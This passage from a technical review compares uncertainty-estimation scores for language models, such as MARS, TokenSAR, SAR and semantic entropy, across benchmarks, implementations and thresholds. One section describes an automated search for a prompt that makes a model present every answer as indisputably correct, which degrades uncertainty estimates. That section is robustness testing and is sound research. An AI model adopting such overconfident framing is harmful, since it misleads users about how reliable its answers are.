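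The calculation suggests that MARS's losses on Llama2-13b-chat are real. If half the answers in each test set were right and the correlation r is 0.9, the losses are between four and seven standard errors. At a correlation of 0.5, they are still between about two and three. MARS's gains on WebQA for Llama3-8b, Mistral-7b and Gemma-7b are 0.004, 0.003 and 0.002, which are within about one standard error even at the higher correlation.

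More questions reduce only this kind of error. The spread between models is a better guide to how a method will do on an untested model. On TriviaQA, the gains of MARS over LNS on the five models are 0.054, 0.051, 0.023, 0.010 and −0.014. Treating these models as a sample gives a mean of 0.025, with a 95% interval from −0.011 to 0.060. For TokenSAR, the mean is 0.050 and the interval runs from 0.028 to 0.073. These intervals are rough because five popular chat models are not a random sample. But they explain how a method can win all 45 comparisons and then lose on the next model. The original 45 shared one prompt, three sets of questions and five models, so winning all of them was weaker evidence than 45 independent wins would have been.

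Marking the answers adds a third source of error. To reduce it, Ielanskyi and colleagues calculate the AUROC under each of several judge models and average the results, rather than first merging the judges' votes into one label. The benefit levels off after about ten judge calls per answer.

### One name, several calculations

Studies disagree partly because their software calculates TokenSAR in different ways under the same name. Duan and colleagues calculated it for each of several sampled answers and took the average. LM-Polygraph, the library mentioned in connection with Focus, calculates it on one answer, which the model produces by always choosing the most probable token.

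Yaldiz and colleagues test TokenSAR with Confidence, which scores one answer, and with LN-PE, which averages over five. The average AUROCs are 0.740 and 0.743 on TriviaQA, and 0.626 and 0.599 on GSM8K. The difference of 0.027 on GSM8K is about as large as the difference between TokenSAR and LNS there, which is 0.028. Someone who compared a one-answer TokenSAR with a sampled LN-PE on GSM8K would attribute a gain of 0.053 to the weights, when about half of it comes from the change in sampling.

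The SE baseline also differs somewhat between papers. Yaldiz and colleagues count each group of answers once, whatever its probability. Ielanskyi and colleagues use a different implementation because, they point out, the standard sampling estimate requires the probability distribution over the groups, which researchers do not have in practice.

Even the published formulas for SentSAR differ. Ielanskyi and colleagues print it with the support from other samples added outside the logarithm. Anyone who implemented the equation as printed would score an answer that resembles the others as more uncertain, the opposite of what their text describes. A missing pair of brackets would explain this, and their code may well be right.

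The TokenSAR that Lin and colleagues described in the CSL experiments also differs, because it compares answers without the question. Two "TokenSAR" results can be compared only if both studies state how many answers they scored, how the model generated them and what text they gave the similarity model.

### The unnormalised product and the length of the answer

The strongest criticism of relevance weighting comes from Ielanskyi and colleagues, who conclude that adjusting token likelihoods by semantic importance "appears to be counterproductive in most settings". They tested TokenSAR and SAR, but not MARS. For question answering, they counted how often each score was among the three best. The first column below uses an average over several judge models, and the second uses the marking rule that suits each score best.

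| Score | Top three, average of judges | Top three, most favourable marking rule |
|---|---|---|
| TokenSAR | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Total surprisal of the most likely answer | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| SAR | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| SentSAR | 43.8% | 55.6% |

The percentages in the first column are all multiples of one sixteenth, so TokenSAR apparently reached the top three in one of 16 tests. A baseline that counts the tokens in the answer and ignores their probabilities did so in five. It is based on the idea that a model writes more when it doesn't know the answer. TokenSAR is also the only score in the table that gained nothing from a favourable marking rule.

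These results don't show that relevance weights made the scores worse. TokenSAR and perplexity both average over the answer and differ only in their weights, and a split of one test to two is not evidence of a difference. The large gaps are between TokenSAR and total surprisal, and between SAR and SentSAR. In both pairs, the weaker score uses a mean where the stronger one uses a product, which removes the effect of answer length. Total surprisal is the average surprisal multiplied by the number of tokens, so it contains extra information if long answers are more often wrong. Averaging with any weights that sum to 1 loses that information.

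If that reading is right, the two sets of results don't conflict. TokenSAR can beat LNS on every model, as Yaldiz and colleagues found, and still do worse than a plain product of token probabilities, which neither they nor Bakman and colleagues tested. A natural next step would be to multiply the relevance-weighted average by the answer's length, L. The weights would then sum to L instead of 1, so the score would keep the effect of length and still discount function words.

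Length normalisation can sometimes help, despite what the paper's summary suggests. In the same count, length-normalised SE was in the top three in 56.2% of tests and unnormalised SE in only 12.5%. Whether to normalise seems to depend on how the score then uses the probabilities. SE adds them up within groups, so without normalisation a long answer with a tiny product would count for almost nothing.

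Counting top-three places also hides how close the methods were. So do the Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, that Ielanskyi and colleagues use to combine their results. Each pair of methods is compared on each combination of model and dataset, and the one with the better result wins. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one that the higher-rated method wins. A win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.1, so a method that is always slightly behind gets a low rating even if a user would never notice the difference.

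The ratings also cover tasks other than question answering. Besides trivia and reading passages, Ielanskyi and colleagues used BigCodeBench, where the model writes Python code, and COLLIE, where it must write text that meets exact constraints. Unit tests and simple checks show whether an output is correct, which avoids using a judge model, with its biases. On code, total surprisal and a score based on the model's internal representations did well.

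A deletion test designed for sentences is unlikely to work on programs. Removing a minus sign ruins a calculation, but a model that rates whether two sentences mean the same thing may give nearly the same rating without it. Many programs fail because of errors in brackets, operators and short keywords, which such a model gives little weight.

Ielanskyi and colleagues also found that all the methods did poorly on pre-trained models without instruction tuning, where a random score was unusually competitive. They recommend evaluating pre-trained and instruction-tuned models separately. Much of the original evidence for SAR, and some of that for MARS, came from pre-trained models, so those early results, though numerous, are limited evidence of how well the methods work on current chat systems.

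### Answer style

TokenSAR's gain over LNS on TriviaQA and Natural Questions was larger in experiments with longer answers. Lin and colleagues tested answers of a few words and found no gain on TriviaQA and a gain of 0.9 points on Natural Questions. Yaldiz and colleagues tested sentence-length answers and found gains of 5.0 and 2.5 points, respectively. The models came from overlapping families, including Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B.

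One would expect this if the weights work by discounting filler. But the comparison is loose, because the chat versions of the models, the judge and possibly the implementation of TokenSAR changed along with the answer style. None of the studies here runs a clean test, which would ask the same model the same questions twice, once for a name and once for a sentence.

If the explanation is right, a user may be able to get much of the benefit without weights by asking for short answers. On TriviaQA, LNS had an average AUROC of 0.88 in Lin and colleagues' experiments and 0.69 in Yaldiz and colleagues'. Not all of that gap comes from answer style, but it is nearly four times TokenSAR's gain.

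### Thresholds

*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* found that LARS did badly when thresholds set on one dataset were used on another. The researchers set each threshold on 500 questions from one dataset and tested it on 1,000 from another. They then measured the average gap between the intended and the actual share of wrong answers caught. The table gives this gap for other scores, and each value is the mean of five runs.

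| Score | Llama-3-8B: Natural Questions to TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B: GSM8K to TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B: TriviaQA to GSM8K | GPT-4o-mini: Natural Questions to TriviaQA | GPT-4o-mini: GSM8K to TriviaQA | GPT-4o-mini: TriviaQA to GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LNS | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.069 |
| MARS | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.088 | 0.046 | 0.040 | 0.049 |
| SE | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.068 | 0.029 | 0.045 | 0.063 |
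| SAR | 0.059 | 0.107 | 0.116 | 0.023 | 0.077 | 0.098 |

MARS misses by less than LNS in five of the six cases, and its average miss is 0.054, compared with 0.075 for LNS. AUROC doesn't measure this benefit. With Llama-3-8B and a threshold chosen on Natural Questions, a system meant to catch 80% of wrong TriviaQA answers would typically be off by about nine percentage points with LNS and two or three with MARS.

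A plausible reason is that LNS depends more than MARS on how much of the question an answer repeats, as in the earlier "Canberra" example. If answers are longer on one dataset than on another, the whole range of LNS scores shifts and the threshold no longer fits. The paper does not test this explanation.

The advantage is less secure than the largest gap suggests. MARS missed by 0.025 on TriviaQA with a threshold from Natural Questions, but by 0.035 with one from TriviaQA itself. A threshold from a different dataset can't really be better, so differences of about 0.01 are probably noise. The paper says only MARS, SE and Eccentricity stay below 0.10 throughout, but by its own figures a variant of Eccentricity does too, with a worst case of 0.098, and LNS exceeds 0.10 by at most 0.003. SAR, which also uses relevance weights, has a larger average miss than LNS.

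### Altered prompts

The same researchers changed the wording around each question and measured the effect on PRR. For most scores, PRR changed little when they put three earlier questions and answers before the new one or introduced one or two typing errors. With GPT-4o-mini on GSM8K, adding earlier problems of the same kind improved PRR for the scores based on token probabilities, perhaps because the problems served as worked examples.

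An instruction to sound certain did more damage. For Llama-3-8B, the researchers wrote the instruction themselves, beginning with "Be confident in your responses". For GPT-4o-mini, they ran an automatic search for the most harmful wording over 15 rounds, using 150 TriviaQA questions and testing each version on LNS and two methods based on agreement between samples. The final instruction told the model to present every answer as indisputably correct. It hurt scores based on token probabilities the most and those based on agreement less.

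Relevance weights don't protect against this. If the instruction raises the probability of a wrong name, a score that puts most of its weight on the name rises too. In the Sydney example, if the name's probability rose from 0.40 to 0.95, a weight of 0.90 on the name would make the wrong answer look slightly safer than equal weights would. The attack was also selected against LNS, which may have made it especially harmful to every method that uses the same inputs.

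### Long answers

*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* also tried to adapt whole-answer scores such as MARS and SAR to longer text, instead of replacing them with claim-level methods such as CCP. GPT-4o-mini divided each text into claims, and the researchers compared three ways of scoring a claim:

- They treated the claim as the answer to the original question.
- They generated a question to which the claim is the answer, and scored the claim against that.
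- They generated such a question and had the model answer it afresh. If the new answer agreed with the claim, its uncertainty became the claim's score. If it disagreed, the claim counted as maximally uncertain.

For the claim that a physicist was born in Warsaw, the second and third methods would use the question "Where was she born?" This turns a sentence from a biography into the kind of short question MARS and TokenSAR were designed for, so the words about the birthplace are the ones that matter.

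On 50 biography questions and 50 questions about objects in 38 fields, the third method generally worked best and the first worst. Generating five questions for each claim and averaging the scores usually helped, but PRR stayed clearly below its level on TriviaQA. It was also lower for the object questions than for the biographies.

The third method succeeds partly because it uses a signal other than token probabilities. It marks every claim that the model contradicts as maximally uncertain. This tests whether two answers agree, and it would have an effect even if the scores for the remaining claims were random. The researchers don't report results for the agreement test alone, so we can't tell how much a better scoring function adds. The method also takes considerable extra work, since asking five questions about each of 30 claims means 150 more questions and answers.

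### Combining scores

Combining several scores can also improve on a single one. The researchers rescaled the scores of the 17 methods that need no labelled answers and took their plain average. On TriviaQA, the average reached a PRR of 0.74 with Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.68 for the best single method, and 0.82 with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.74. On GSM8K, the average was slightly worse than the best method, at 0.56 against 0.59 with Llama-3-8B and 0.63 against 0.64 with GPT-4o-mini.

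The rescaling needs about 100 example questions but no marked answers. It does require running all 17 methods, many of which need extra samples. The gain on TriviaQA suggests that the methods make different mistakes, so a relevance-weighted score could be worth including in a combination even where it adds little on its own. However, the paper doesn't report results with MARS or SAR left out.

### Newer models

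*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the most recent models in any of these comparisons, though they are still well behind the strongest systems of late 2026. It tests 21 methods on five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families, using TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The models either answer directly or reason first. It evaluates the methods with seven measures of ranking, calibration and coverage, which is how often a set of candidate answers contains a right one.

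Deg and EigV, two methods that compare sampled answers without using token probabilities, had the best overall results. Deg is the average dissimilarity between the samples. With five samples, it is 0 if they all mean the same and 0.8 if they have nothing in common. EigV is calculated from the same similarities and roughly counts the distinct meanings, so it runs from 1 to 5.

Their success fits the earlier evidence that agreement between samples is a stronger signal than better weights on one answer, but they don't succeed on every dataset. In Yaldiz and colleagues' experiments, Deg (there called Degree Matrix) beat every hand-made score for a single answer on TriviaQA, but on GSM8K it averaged 0.599, the same as LNS and below TokenSAR's 0.626. They suggest that models of sentence similarity handle numbers badly. Such a model rates two solutions that differ in one digit as nearly identical,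 although one of them is wrong. Ou and colleagues also stress that a method's usefulness depends on the task and on whether the model reasons before it answers.

They also report that every method gives lower uncertainty estimates for larger models, at least among the models whose internals they could read. A uniform shift wouldn't change the AUROC within one model, but it would make a threshold set on a smaller model unreliable for a larger one, and companies often switch to larger models.

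### The first token and other simple rivals

If most of the uncertainty about a name is in its first token, a score may not need the rest. *The First Token Knows* (2026) uses only the first content-bearing token of an answer. Such a score needs a second model or deletions only if finding that token requires them.

The "It is Canberra" example shows the appeal of using the first content-bearing token. When the name splits into "Can" at 0.50 and "berra" at 0.99, that token gives 0.50, which reflects the model's actual uncertainty about the capital, while MARS gives 0.77.

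Scoring only the first token is risky for dates, because Llama 2 writes them digit by digit. Suppose the four digits of "1968" have probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.60 and 0.50. The first token's score is 0.99, which doesn't reflect the uncertainty in the last two digits, while an equally weighted geometric mean of all four is 0.74. Names that begin alike cause the same problem, since "John" is the first token of both John Adams and John Quincy Adams.

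The re-measurements described here leave open whether elaborate weights beat using the first token alone. Neither Yaldiz and colleagues nor Ielanskyi and colleagues test a first-token score, and it is not among the 19 methods in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*. The closest substitute is the lowest token probability in the answer, which also relies on a single token. It reached the top three in two of Ielanskyi and colleagues' 16 tests, while TokenSAR did so in one, so these results give no evidence that TokenSAR's deletions justify the extra computation.

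These studies also lack a control with shuffled weights, which would keep each answer's weights but assign them to its tokens at random. Random weights have no covariance with surprisal, so a shuffled TokenSAR is LNS (the plain average surprisal) with added noise that averages to zero. In the Mars and Sydney example, the right answer scores higher in three of the nine ways of placing the large weight in each answer. A method that beats LNS as consistently as TokenSAR does would therefore almost certainly beat its own shuffled version.

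A stricter control would give each answer the weights of another answer of the same length, which would preserve any tendency to favour certain positions. In an answer such as "The capital city of Australia is Canberra", the informative word comes last, as it does in most sentences that restate a question. A rule that always favoured the last few tokens would do well on such answers without measuring relevance. If TokenSAR kept most of its gain with the swapped weights, the gain would come from where answers tend to put their key word, and a fixed rule could replace the similarity model with no extra computation.
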